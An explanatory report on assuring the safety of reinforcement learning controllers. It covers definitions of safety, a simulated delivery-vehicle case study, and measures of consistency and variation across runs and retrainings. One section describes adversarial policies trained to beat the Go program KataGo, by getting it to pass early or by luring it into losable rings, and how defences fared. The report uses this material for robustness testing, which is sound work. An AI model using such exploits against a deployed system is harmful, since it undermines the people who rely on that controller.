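# Safety assurance of reinforcement learning controllers: consistent and efficient performance across operating conditions

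## What is a reinforcement learning controller, and what does it mean to assure one?

A controller is the part of a machine or process that turns measurements into commands. A thermostat turns a temperature into a switch position, and an autopilot turns airspeed and attitude into movements of the control surfaces. Engineers usually write the rule for doing this themselves, using equations that describe the system being controlled. In reinforcement learning (RL), a computer finds the rule by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts the rule to improve its scores. This method is attractive when nobody can write good equations for the process, or when the consequences of an action come long after it. Assuring such a controller means giving people who did not build it good reasons, backed by evidence, to believe it will be acceptably safe for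 their intended use.

### How the learning works

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) works through a small example in which a wheeled vehicle has to carry goods to a goal in a simulated arena. The arena contains one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could harm the cargo, all placed at random for each mission. The vehicle detects the goal, the zones and the obstacle with three rings of sixteen range sensors. It starts with 250 units of energy and loses one at every time step, whatever it does.

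The *agent* is the software that learns and decides. The *state* is the condition of the vehicle and its surroundings at one moment. The agent observes only part of the state, through 48 range readings. These leave out the remaining energy, so the agent cannot learn to drive the vehicle differently when its supply runs low. An *action* is a pair of wheel speeds, each between −1 and 1. After every action, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a single number. Here the reward is how much closer the vehicle has come to the goal, multiplied by a constant, minus 0.1 inside an unsafe zone and minus 10 for hitting the obstacle. A *run* is one complete mission, the *return* is the total reward over a run, and the *policy* is the rule that maps observations to actions.

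The designers chose those penalties, and so chose how much each kind of harm counts. A hundred time steps in the unsafe zones carry the same total penalty as one collision. Whether that ratio is right depends on the consequences for cargo and people, and the learning algorithm cannot determine it.

Imrie and colleagues train the controller with a standard algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient, which uses two neural networks. The actor is the policy itself, and it takes 48 numbers as input and outputs two wheel speeds. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates the return that will follow. As experience comes in, the algorithm corrects the critic using the rewards received, then shifts the actor towards actions that the critic scores more highly. After training, the vehicle needs only the actor, which is called a *frozen policy* if it never changes from then on.

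Theorists write this loop as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). In the notation of Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, an MDP has six parts: a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, a reward function *r*, the probabilities *P* with which an action leads from one state to another, the distribution *μ* of starting states, and a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action and not on the route that led there. Training searches for the policy *π* with the highest expected return:

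$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^{2}R_2+\gamma^{3}R_3+\cdots\big]$$

Here *R*₀ is the reward for the first step, *R*₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The function *r* computes each reward from the state, the action and the next state. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over all the runs the policy could produce. The discount factor *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards, so at *γ* = 0.99 a collision 100 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as a collision now. Standard RL training improves only this average.

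### Why training happens in simulation

A vehicle that learns by trial and error makes mistakes during training. Imrie and colleagues planned 500 training missions of up to 500 time steps each, or at most 250,000 decisions, for what is close to a toy problem, and the vehicle repeatedly hit the obstacle. Such errors would be unacceptable in a real car or drug pump, so developers train the agent in a simulator, a program that takes a state and an action and computes the next state. Simulation is also faster and cheaper than wearing out real machines. Some teams then fine-tune the agent on the physical system.

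The drawback of training in simulation is the *simulation gap*, the difference between how the simulator and the real system behave. The agent learns only from the simulator, so an incorrect value for friction or sensor delay can lead it to learn the wrong behaviour. Imrie and colleagues therefore hold simulators to the standards that assurance engineers apply to datasets. The simulated dynamics must match the real ones, the simulated conditions must cover those the system will meet, the inputs must resemble those from the deployed sensors, and the training must visit and revisit enough of the possible states. Their own vehicle exists only in simulation, so it has no such gap, and they leave a physical robot to future work.

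### The vocabulary of assurance

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, and an *accident* is the harm that results when a hazard is not controlled well enough. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) gives the example of a canister of high-pressure gas, where the gas is the hazard and a violent rupture is the accident. A stronger canister wall lowers the risk of rupture, and a pressure release valve lowers it further.

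A *safety requirement* is a testable statement, derived from a hazard, that the controller must satisfy. For the delivery vehicle, Imrie and colleagues used a hazard and operability study, which is a structured search for ways a system can depart from its intended behaviour. They found that a total of about 20 time steps in the unsafe zones during a mission put the cargo at substantial risk. They also reasoned that a damaged vehicle endangers the people who recover it. They therefore required that the vehicle reach the goal with energy left with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and have a collision probability of no more than 0.1. These figures are illustrative and are far too lax for any system that moves among people.

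Requirements hold within an *operating domain*, the stated set of conditions in which the controller may work. The vehicle's domain is an arena with one obstacle, eight zones and one goal, in any unoccupied positions. A second obstacle would put the vehicle outside its domain, and test results from inside the domain would no longer be evidence of its safety. A domain can easily shift unnoticed. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out the method that the vehicle study adapts to RL, gives the example of software that predicts deaths among Covid-19 patients in intensive care. The software is highly sensitive to each hospital's rules for admitting patients to intensive care, and those rules change with the number of free beds.

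*Verification* checks that the controller meets its written requirements. *Validation* checks that those requirements are the right ones, given the hazards and the real conditions of use. A small error in the vehicle study illustrates why both are necessary. Its verification team translated the requirements into logical formulas for an automatic checker, but the printed formulas swap the code numbers for "collided" and "reached the goal". As printed, they require a collision on at least 60 per cent of missions. The reported results fit the intended reading, so the error is probably only in print, but a checker using the printed formulas could have verified the wrong requirement.

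An *assurance case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Hawkins and colleagues call it a safety case.

Here is the evidence that verification produced for the vehicle:

| | Requirement | 500 missions with random positions | 250 missions starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
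| Average time steps in unsafe zones | no more than 20 on a mission | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Collided with the obstacle | no more than 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle appears to pass on random missions, but it misses two of its three targets when it starts 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should revise their plans. The vehicle falls short by six successful missions out of 250, which could easily be chance, but it spends 50% longer in unsafe zones.

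The apparent pass in the middle row also does not show that the vehicle met the requirement as written. The requirement limits the time on each mission, but the team compared that limit with an average. Many missions could have had times well above 20 even though the average was 15.5.

### Why a controller is harder to assure than a classifier

Assurance methods for machine learning were mostly developed for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled with the right answer. Hawkins and colleagues write mainly about supervised learning, especially classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) added reinforcement learning to its AI guidance only in its latest draft.

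With labelled data, a requirement can be very exact. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, software draws boxes around pedestrians in camera images, and no box may be more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would contain the whole person. An engineer can test this by collecting photographs, drawing the correct boxes by hand and counting the failures. The delivery vehicle cannot be tested this way because nobody knows the correct wheel speeds for each set of 48 readings, which the training was meant to find. Several actions may also be equally good in a given state, and whether a particular one was safe can depend on what the policy does next. Imrie and colleagues therefore judge the vehicle by its behaviour over whole sequences of steps, so the requirements for the learned component largely coincide with those for the system it controls.

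A policy's output also affects its next input, whereas a detector's answer to one test photograph has no effect on the next photograph. If the vehicle steers slightly left, all 48 readings change. The controller and the physical system form a *closed loop*, in which each affects the other's next step. A pedestrian detector inside a self-driving car is in a loop too, but engineers can first examine it on its own. In a closed loop, small errors can accumulate until the vehicle reaches states that it rarely met in training, where there is least reason to trust its policy. Recorded test data also loses much of its value, because a retrained policy will visit different states from those in the recording. Imrie and colleagues therefore replace the datasets of the original method with three plans, one for training, one for the developers' own tests and one for independent verification, and they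 keep the last of these from the developers.

Harm also does not always happen at a single moment. The vehicle can spend twenty time steps in an unsafe zone without breaking a requirement. It breaks one on the twenty-first, although its action on that step is no different from the previous twenty. The reward does not mark the limit either, because the penalty is 0.1 per step both before and after it. An engineer investigating such a failure needs a record of the whole sequence, whereas someone investigating a misread photograph might need only the photograph.

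Even when training works correctly, maximizing expected return can favor a policy that occasionally performs disastrously, because ordinary runs can offset rare disasters in the average. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) reproduces a small decision problem, published by Matthias Heger in 1994, with two policies to choose from. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2*γ* and the second 310 + 2*γ*, so standard training prefers the first. On its worst run, however, the first policy collects only 44 + 2*γ*, while the second still collects 310 + 2*γ*, which is 266 points more.

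Heger proposed an algorithm that instead trains for the best worst-case return. Chris Gaskett tried it in 2003, in a simulated world with a cliff and some randomness in the movements, and found it extremely pessimistic. A policy that prepares only for the worst conceivable run may be of little use on the others. A common alternative is the constrained MDP, in which the policy must maximise return while keeping one or more costs below set limits.

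Bragg and Habli raise a different concern, that a system still learning in service may come to make different decisions from those it made when safety engineers examined it. Freezing the policy removes this concern but does not address missing labels, closed loops, slow harms or the average.

### What researchers mean by "safe"

Researchers call work on these problems safe RL, but they disagree on what the term covers. The most widely used definition, from García and Fernández, is learning a policy that maximizes expected return in tasks that also require reasonable performance, respect for safety constraints, or both. These requirements may apply during learning, deployment, or both.

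This broad definition covers a method that prevents crashes during training but guarantees nothing afterwards, as well as one that does the reverse. For a policy that is trained in a simulator and then frozen, safety matters during deployment, because simulated crashes don't injure anyone. "Reasonable" performance is also undefined until someone sets a numerical threshold.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez sort the definitions in the literature into four meanings:

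- Consistent performance: the agent always performs well across varied conditions. This comes close to what other researchers call robust RL.
- Keeping constraints: the agent stays within limits that the system defines.
- The right objective: the reward matches what people actually want from the task.
- Accepting human intervention: people have a way to step in, such as an emergency stop.

García and Fernández's definition covers consistent performance and constraints. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez adopt it and add the other two. They regard an emergency stop or some similar mechanism as mandatory in every real application, but they do not think an emergency stop makes an agent safe by itself.

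They are even stricter about the objective, arguing that if the reward is wrong, no algorithm, however good, can make the agent safe. The delivery vehicle's reward formula shows how small the error can be. As printed, it subtracts a penalty that is already negative, so a vehicle trained on it would earn ten points for crashing. The low collision rate suggests that the code uses the correct sign. A correctly written formula can also reward unsafe behaviour. Imrie and colleagues imagine a vehicle that learns to make every journey in reverse, which might score well and still endanger the load.

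*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes two other definitions of safety. Under the first, people label certain states unsafe, and the agent is safe if it never enters them. Under the second, the agent is safe if it can always get back to any state it has left, so that its errors are reversible. A controller can meet one of these definitions and still fail the requirements of a particular job. For example, a delivery vehicle that could always back out of an unsafe zone would satisfy the second definition even if it stayed in the zone long enough to ruin the cargo. Readers therefore can't tell much from a claim that a controller is "safe" unless they know which definition it uses.

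The rest of this report focuses mainly on whether the controller performs consistently and satisfies its constraints. It discusses human intervention and the choice of the right objective where they affect either of these.

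## What does consistent performance mean, and do learned controllers achieve it?

A controller performs consistently when it meets its required performance throughout its operating domain, on every run and over time, not just on average. To check this, engineers divide the domain into *operating cells*, such as ranges of wind speed and load, and report results for each cell. Standard RL training aims only to improve the average return, and experiments with simulated robots and games suggest that it often doesn't produce consistency as a by-product. Policies with good averages can vary a lot from one run to the next, and a superhuman game-playing program can lose repeatedly to a weak opponent.

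### Four kinds of consistency

People use the word "consistent" for four different things:

- Across operating conditions: the controller does about as well in a strong wind as in a calm, or with a full load as with an empty one. The delivery vehicle lacked this, since it spent half as long again in unsafe zones when it started near the obstacle.
- Across repeated runs in the same condition: results stay close together when only chance differs, for instance through sensor noise.
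- Across retrainings: the same training program produces equally good policies when it starts from different *random seeds*. A seed is a number that fixes the program's random choices, such as the initial values in its neural networks.
- Over time in service: the controller does as well after a year of use as on its first day.

A frozen policy needs all of these except consistency across retrainings. Its performance can still decline as bearings wear, sensors lose accuracy, and operators find new uses for the machine. Differences between retrainings don't affect the people around a delivery vehicle, because they encounter only the deployed policy. Those differences become a safety matter when the developer retrains the policy, perhaps to fix a fault. If policies trained with different random seeds perform very differently, test results for the old policy are poor evidence about its replacement.

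### Consistent results do not require identical actions

A drone that holds its position in gusty wind has to keep changing the direction it pushes. If it repeated the same commands on every flight, it would drift away. Identical actions are therefore a bad test of a controller, and they are also easy to achieve. In *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026) want retrained policies to act alike, but they point out that a training method could satisfy this by always producing the same constant policy, so they also ask for high return.

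Theorists have an even stricter notion. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) uses a definition under which a training algorithm *𝒜* is *ρ*-replicable if

$$\Pr\big[\mathcal{A}(S_1;r)\neq\mathcal{A}(S_2;r)\big]\le\rho$$

Here *S*₁ and *S*₂ are two separately collected sets of experience, and *r* is the algorithm's internal randomness, which is the same in both runs. In RL, the condition requires both training runs to produce the same policy with probability at least 1 − *ρ*. An algorithm that always produced the same dangerous policy would satisfy this condition.

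Policies can also earn similar returns while behaving very differently. Hussing and colleagues compared three policies trained separately with the same method on a simulated running robot. One started with a small hop, another walked at first, and the third began with a medium hop, then made larger jumps. Such differences can matter a great deal where people working nearby have learned to expect a particular movement, or where engineers have studied how one gait fails and then receive a policy that uses another.

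### How to measure consistency

Suppose engineers test two policies in 100 equally common conditions. Policy A always scores 90. Policy B always scores 100 in 95 of the conditions and −100 in the other five. Both average 90, so standard training, which maximizes the average score, does not favor either one.

The simplest measure of spread is the standard deviation. For *n* scores *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the mean and standard deviation are

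$$\bar{x}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\qquad\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}$$

Another measure of spread is the *interquartile range*, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A *lower quantile*, *q*_α, is the score at or below which the worst fraction *α* of results fall. With 100 results, the 5% quantile is the fifth-lowest score.

*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over that worst fraction. It comes from finance, and Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as

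$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(X)=\mathbb{E}\big[X\mid X\le q_{\alpha}(X)\big]$$

where *X* is the result of a run. Here is how the two policies compare:

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 90 | 90 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 43.6 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| 5% quantile | 90 | −100 |
| 10% quantile | 90 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 90 | −100 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 90 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 90 | 50 |

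The interquartile range is zero for both policies because it excludes the bottom quarter of the results, where all of B's failures lie. The 10% quantile is misleading here because it ranks B above A. A quantile doesn't reflect failures that are rarer than its level. CVaR does, but it dilutes them as the fraction of worst results it averages grows, so any reported CVaR has to include that fraction.

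The CVaR formula also needs care when many results tie. B's tenth-lowest score is 100, and none of its scores are higher, so applying the formula literally would average all 100 conditions and give 90. The table instead averages only the ten lowest scores, which is what CVaR is meant to measure.

None of these figures identifies *where* a policy fails. For that, engineers can compute the average result in each operating cell *c* and take the lowest:

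$$J_{\text{worst cell}}(\pi)=\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}\big[X\mid \text{the run is in cell } c\big]$$

This depends heavily on how they draw the cells. Suppose they sort the 100 conditions into 20 cells of five. If B's five failures all fall in one cell, that cell scores −100 and the problem is obvious. If the failures fall in five different cells, each of those cells averages 60, which might pass. Grouping conditions by the physical causes of failure is therefore much more useful than just making the cells the same size.

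The *robust Markov decision process* builds the worst case into the training objective. An ordinary MDP has a single set of transition probabilities *P*. In the robust version that Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez present, there is a whole set of possibilities, 𝒫, and training seeks the policy with the best return under the worst of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\big[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^{2}R_2+\cdots\big]$$

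The symbol "inf" means, in effect, the lowest value over the set. For a vehicle, 𝒫 might contain every level of tyre grip between wet ice and dry tarmac. If each of the 100 conditions above is one member of 𝒫, Policy A scores 90 and Policy B scores −100, so the robust objective selects A. But if the designers leave out the five conditions in which B fails, B scores 100 and the objective selects B. The objective protects only against the conditions that the designers include in 𝒫. It also averages over chance within each condition, so a policy that crashes on one run in a thousand at every level of grip could still score well.

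### How much does one policy vary between runs?

Chan and colleagues at Google Research and the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to give RL researchers a standard set of reliability measures. They measured variation within a training run, between training runs, and between repeated runs of a finished policy. For each, they used the interquartile range to measure spread and CVaR to measure risk, because the interquartile range leaves out the tails. Their "across time" measures concern how smoothly a policy improves during training, so they provide no evidence about performance over time in service.

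Chan and colleagues trained five algorithms 30 times each on a set of simulated robot tasks, then ran each final policy 30 times. Two algorithms, SAC and TD3, had the highest median returns, but both did relatively poorly on spread and risk after training. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. These comparisons only rank the algorithms, so they do not establish that any was too unreliable for a particular job. Chan and colleagues had also tuned the robot controllers' settings for final performance, which may have favoured return over reliability. Researchers still use the measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), for example, applies CVaR to repeated runs of fixed policies that defend computer networks.

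In *Beyond Expected Return*, Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) studied the finished policy. They defined *policy reproducibility* as how closely a policy's results agree across many runs under the same kind of uncertainty. They trained ten policies for each combination of algorithm, robot and disturbance, then ran each policy 256 times. They measured spread with the *median absolute deviation* (MAD), the typical distance of a run's return from the median return. Training and testing used the same disturbances, so none of the variation came from unfamiliar conditions.

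One of the algorithms, R-ES, is their own. It tries out many small changes to a policy and keeps those that improve a weighted sum of average return and repeatability. These are some of the results for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot:

| Disturbance | SAC, mean return | SAC, MAD | R-ES, mean return | R-ES, MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied starting state | 7,269 | 1.70 | 5,156 | 0.11 |
| Noise in the actions | 6,752 | 119.22 | 4,790 | 0.55 |
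| Noise in the observations | −184 | 56.34 | 4,644 | 0.15 |

To choose between such policies, Flageat and colleagues recommend a *lower confidence bound*, the mean return minus *α* times the spread, where the user sets *α* according to how much repeatability matters. With varied starting states, SAC's spread is tiny compared with its return, and R-ES scores higher only if *α* is above about 1,300. It is hard to think of an application in which reducing the spread by one point would justify losing 1,300 points of return. With noisy actions, the threshold is about 17, which is more plausible. With noisy observations, there is no trade-off because SAC fails to learn the task.

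Flageat and colleagues write that R-ES-type methods were more reproducible under every noise condition, but their figures for the second robot, HalfCheetah, do not fully support this. With noise in the policy's parameters, the plain version of the method had a MAD of 200, against 126 for SAC. R-ES did better than the plain version throughout, but was slightly worse than SAC when the parameters were noisy.

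MAD also works poorly in the motivating example, where one robot cooks a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, while a second cooks a decent breakfast every day. If all the superb breakfasts score alike, more than half of the first robot's results equal the median, so its MAD is zero. The recommended formula then rates the two robots equally despite the burnt eggs. Policy B has the same problem. Outliers have little effect on MAD, which makes it stable when there are few test runs, but in safety work the outliers are usually what matters. Replacing MAD with CVaR over the worst 5% or 15% of mornings would distinguish the two robots.

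Evidence from physical machines is scarcer. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports tests on a low-cost robot arm in which the same saved policy did not get the same score twice. These policies learned by copying demonstrations, not by RL, so the result shows only that a frozen policy's performance can vary on real hardware. In one comparison, two policies from different seeds were about equally poor at the first grasp, and both usually missed the ball. After missing, one recovered and reached the ball in 7 of 10 attempts, while the other did so in 2 of 20.

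### How much do retrained policies differ?

Researchers have known for years that random seeds matter in RL, but they have usually trained too few policies to see how much. According to *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026), it is now standard to report results from 5 to 20 seeds. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) used 100 seeds for each task. They trained PPO and SAC, two popular algorithms, on 59 simulated control tasks, and compared them on 48 of those tasks with TD-MPC and TD-MPC2, which also learn a model of the system.

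Their measure of variation takes the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the 100 trainings and divides it by the full range of possible scores:

$$\text{variation}=\frac{q_{0.95}-q_{0.05}}{\text{highest possible score}-\text{lowest possible score}}$$

Over the last 100,000 steps of training, this averaged 33% for PPO, 25% for SAC, 17% for TD-MPC2 and 11% for TD-MPC across 21 tasks on which every algorithm had some success. It never exceeded 5% in the supervised learning experiments. On the walker-stand task, where the maximum score is 1,000, scores from different PPO training runs ranged from about 200 to 900.

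The usual summaries of training results can be misleading. About 30% of PPO trainings failed on a pendulum swing-up task, but the band of one standard deviation around the mean did not include the failures. The scores formed two clusters, and a mean with a band around it describes neither. A statistical test rejected a normal distribution for about two-thirds of the PPO and SAC results. Many papers instead give confidence intervals for the mean, which shrink as researchers add seeds even though the policies vary as much as before.

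These percentages have two limitations. Tanaka and Mahmood measure returns while the agent is still learning, so part of the variation reflects how quickly each agent learned rather than how good its final policy was. Measuring only the last 100,000 steps reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Low variation can also mean that every training run failed, which is why they left 27 tasks out of the main comparison. TD-MPC, the most consistent of the four algorithms, scored below 200 out of 1,000 on 17 of the 48 tasks even at its 95th percentile.

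Smaller studies show the same effect, though its size varies a lot. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a training system that makes training fully repeatable on a hovering task. Five training runs with the same seed produced policies with identical parameters. Five runs with different seeds produced final returns with a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. Fixing the seed helps developers find bugs, but it only hides the variation, because they still have no reason to think the chosen seed is typical.

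*CRAX* (2026) examines how many seeds researchers need, using eight safe RL tasks. With 3 seeds, the methods' confidence intervals overlapped for most of training, so the methods could not be ranked. On most tasks, going beyond 5 seeds helped little. On two tasks, however, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three policies happened to perform more alike than the full set of 20.

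Some kinds of RL seem to vary less between seeds. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026) studies agents that learn to reach goals using only a fixed set of recorded data. It describes the variation between seeds as small, with an average variance in the success rate of 0.0025 to 0.0043 depending on the environment. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is therefore about 5 to 7 percentage points. That is small enough for comparing algorithms, but might not be for a safety engineer working to a 10% limit on collisions.

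Hussing and colleagues tried to reduce the variation at its source. Many RL algorithms choose actions with probabilities that depend on *Q*(*s*,*a*), the estimated return from taking action *a* in state *s*:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto \exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

The *temperature* *α* controls how random the choice is. At a low temperature the policy nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate, so two trainings with slightly different estimates can end up doing completely different things. At a high temperature small differences in the estimates hardly matter. Hussing and colleagues prove that if the temperature in a state is at least the largest disagreement between the two sets of estimates divided by a constant *κ*, the two policies stay within a fixed distance of each other:

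$$\alpha(s)\ge\frac{\max_a|Q_1(s,a)-Q_2(s,a)|}{\kappa}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1\,\|\,\pi_2)\le 2\kappa$$

Here *D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The proof assumes a finite number of actions and the same temperature for both policies.

In practice, one training run has no access to the estimates from another. QED, a method from Hussing and colleagues, uses the disagreement between the two critics that many algorithms already train side by side as a stand-in. The policy acts more randomly where the critics disagree and less randomly as they converge. On 18 simulated tasks with ten seeds each, QED reduced the divergence between policies by about two orders of magnitude with little loss of return. At its strongest setting, it reduced return by about 5% with MAD-SAC as the base algorithm and by more than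 10% with SAC.

More similar policies did not always produce more similar returns. The variation in return fell by up to 50% with MAD-SAC but did not fall with SAC, because some SAC training runs became unstable and failed. Variation here means the width of a confidence interval around an average, the kind of statistic that Tanaka and Mahmood warn against. Every case used ten seeds, though, so a narrower interval probably reflects a narrower spread. Making policies behave alike looks feasible, but engineers would still need to check for the occasional training run that fails.

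### What happens when conditions change?

The usual way to test a policy outside its training conditions is a *procedurally generated* benchmark, in which a program builds a new layout for each run. Researchers train the policy on some layouts and test it on others, so it can't succeed by memorising. OpenAI's Procgen benchmark, released in 2019, did this for sixteen simple video games, and policies trained on only a few layouts did much worse on new ones. The delivery vehicle's randomly arranged arena works on the same principle. But such tests draw the new layouts from the same generator as the old ones, so a high score is weak evidence about how the policy would handle an arrangement that the generator almost never produces.

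The board game Go provides a striking example of this. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether it still had weaknesses. They trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat one frozen version of KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo would respond in any position, but it could not read KataGo's internal parameters and could make only legal moves.

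KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. More search, measured in *visits* per move, makes it stronger. The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules of Go. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a hand-written rule against passing too early and trained another adversary.

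This adversary found a more serious weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring, which KataGo doesn't detect until it is too late. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, enough to play well above the level of the best humans. Even with ten million visits, KataGo lost 72% of the games. The adversary loses to human amateurs. Human experts have learned to use the trick without a computer's help, and it also works against other top Go programs.

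KataGo's developer responded by adding ring positions to its training, and Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result along with two defences of their own. One of these was an arms race, with nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. For each defence, they trained fresh adversaries:

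| Defended program | Games won by a new ring-attack adversary, at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

The figure for the December 2023 version is from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research by FAR.AI, the organisation behind much of it. The adversaries received different amounts of training, so the table does not rank the defences. It does show that an adversary could often beat each defended program, even when that program used far more search than KataGo needs to outplay people.

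The defences gave some protection. The version trained on ring positions never lost to the original adversary, and the program produced by the nine rounds lost only a few per cent of its games against the attacks it had seen. But each defence covered little beyond the known attacks. One new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games at 512 visits, but in only 4% at 4,096. To a human, the new rings looked like small variations on the old ones and were no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or letting the program keep updating itself as opponents probe it. Continual updating would give up the advantage of a frozen policy in a safety-critical controller.

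### Why high average skill did not bound the worst case

There were good reasons to expect KataGo to perform consistently. It is extremely strong, and it trained entirely by self-play, against an opponent that was trying to beat it. Idealised versions of self-play provably end in a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually difficult to attack.

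The arithmetic of averages shows why this was not enough. In the earlier example, scores run from −100 to 100. If a fraction *p* of conditions scores −100, the mean can be no higher than 100 − 200*p*, so a policy with a mean of 90 can score −100 in up to 5% of conditions. Policy B does so in exactly 5%. The average therefore limits how common the worst failures are, but only in the mix of conditions that produced it, and it places no limit on how bad they are. At a site where the five bad conditions made up half of all runs, Policy B's mean would drop from 90 to 0.

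KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its strength comes from handling the positions that arise in those games. Large rings were evidently so rare there that KataGo did not learn to judge them, and this weakness barely affected its results. The adversary changed the mix of positions by steering every game towards rings. The transformer version had the same weakness, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the type of network was not the cause. They think self-play is a likely explanation, because playing only a copy of oneself discourages exploration, but they have not ruled out a more general weakness of deep learning.

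A controller that trains alone can have the same problem. It learns from the states its own actions lead to, so the better it becomes at avoiding dangerous states, the less practice it gets at recovering from them. A policy that almost never skids in training may have an excellent average return but be unable to recover from a skid.

### Isn't a game opponent harsher than nature?

An engineer could reasonably object that the Go results are about security and have little to do with whether a pump or a vehicle will work reliably, because ordinary operating conditions such as wind and friction are not chosen to exploit a controller's weaknesses. The ring adversary needed up to 14% of the computation that went into KataGo, as well as the ability to query KataGo at will.

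The objection is right that an adversary's 97% win rate does not estimate how often a controller will fail in ordinary use. It also implies that the defences are more useful against natural disturbances than against adversaries. Training on known failures made the original attack useless, and natural disturbances will not adapt to get around that training.

But several of the failures above happened without any opponent. SAC failed on the four-legged robot when the robot's sensors were noisy, even though it had trained with the same noise. Nearly a third of PPO training runs failed on the pendulum. Even in Go, some failures did not need a tailor-made opponent. The original adversary, which amateurs can beat, had never trained against the transformer program but still won 2.5% of their games when the program used 512 visits.

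A deployed fleet can regularly meet situations that are too rare to show up in testing. Suppose a dangerous situation comes up on one mission in 10,000. A test of 500 missions would probably miss it, but a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each make ten deliveries a day would meet it about once a day. Conditions also don't occur in the proportions set by a test plan. A vehicle at a windy port might face its worst operating cell every afternoon, and a cold spell could put a whole fleet into the same bad cell on the same morning. These shifts happen without anyone intending harm, and Policy B would do badly in all of them.

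Engineers can therefore use the adversary's methods themselves. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez describe training schemes in which a second policy controls the simulator's parameters, such as friction, and tries to lower the controller's return while the controller tries to raise it. This closely resembles the nine rounds of attack and defence in Go, so a controller that withstands the adversary it trained with still needs testing against a new one. Other searches take less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations in which an agent plays badly and does not need to train an opponent. When a search finds a failure, engineers still have to work out how often the situation would occur in service, which depends more on the site and its weather than on the controller.

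## What does efficient performance mean, and when is it a safety matter?

A controller performs efficiently when it does its task within stated limits on time, energy, computation and needless interventions. Inefficiency often just costs money, but it can also be a hazard. A braking command that comes too late does not prevent a crash, a drone with an empty battery falls, and people switch off a system that keeps raising false alarms. Extra caution can make a controller less efficient, so designers have to trade off caution against efficiency.

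### Four senses of efficiency

- Task efficiency: how much time, energy or material the controller uses, or how much work it completes in an hour.
- Freedom from needless caution: how rarely the controller stops, takes a detour or raises an alarm when there is no danger.
- Computational efficiency: how long the controller takes to choose an action in the worst case, and how much memory it needs.
- Sample efficiency: how much experience the agent needs in training before it performs well enough.

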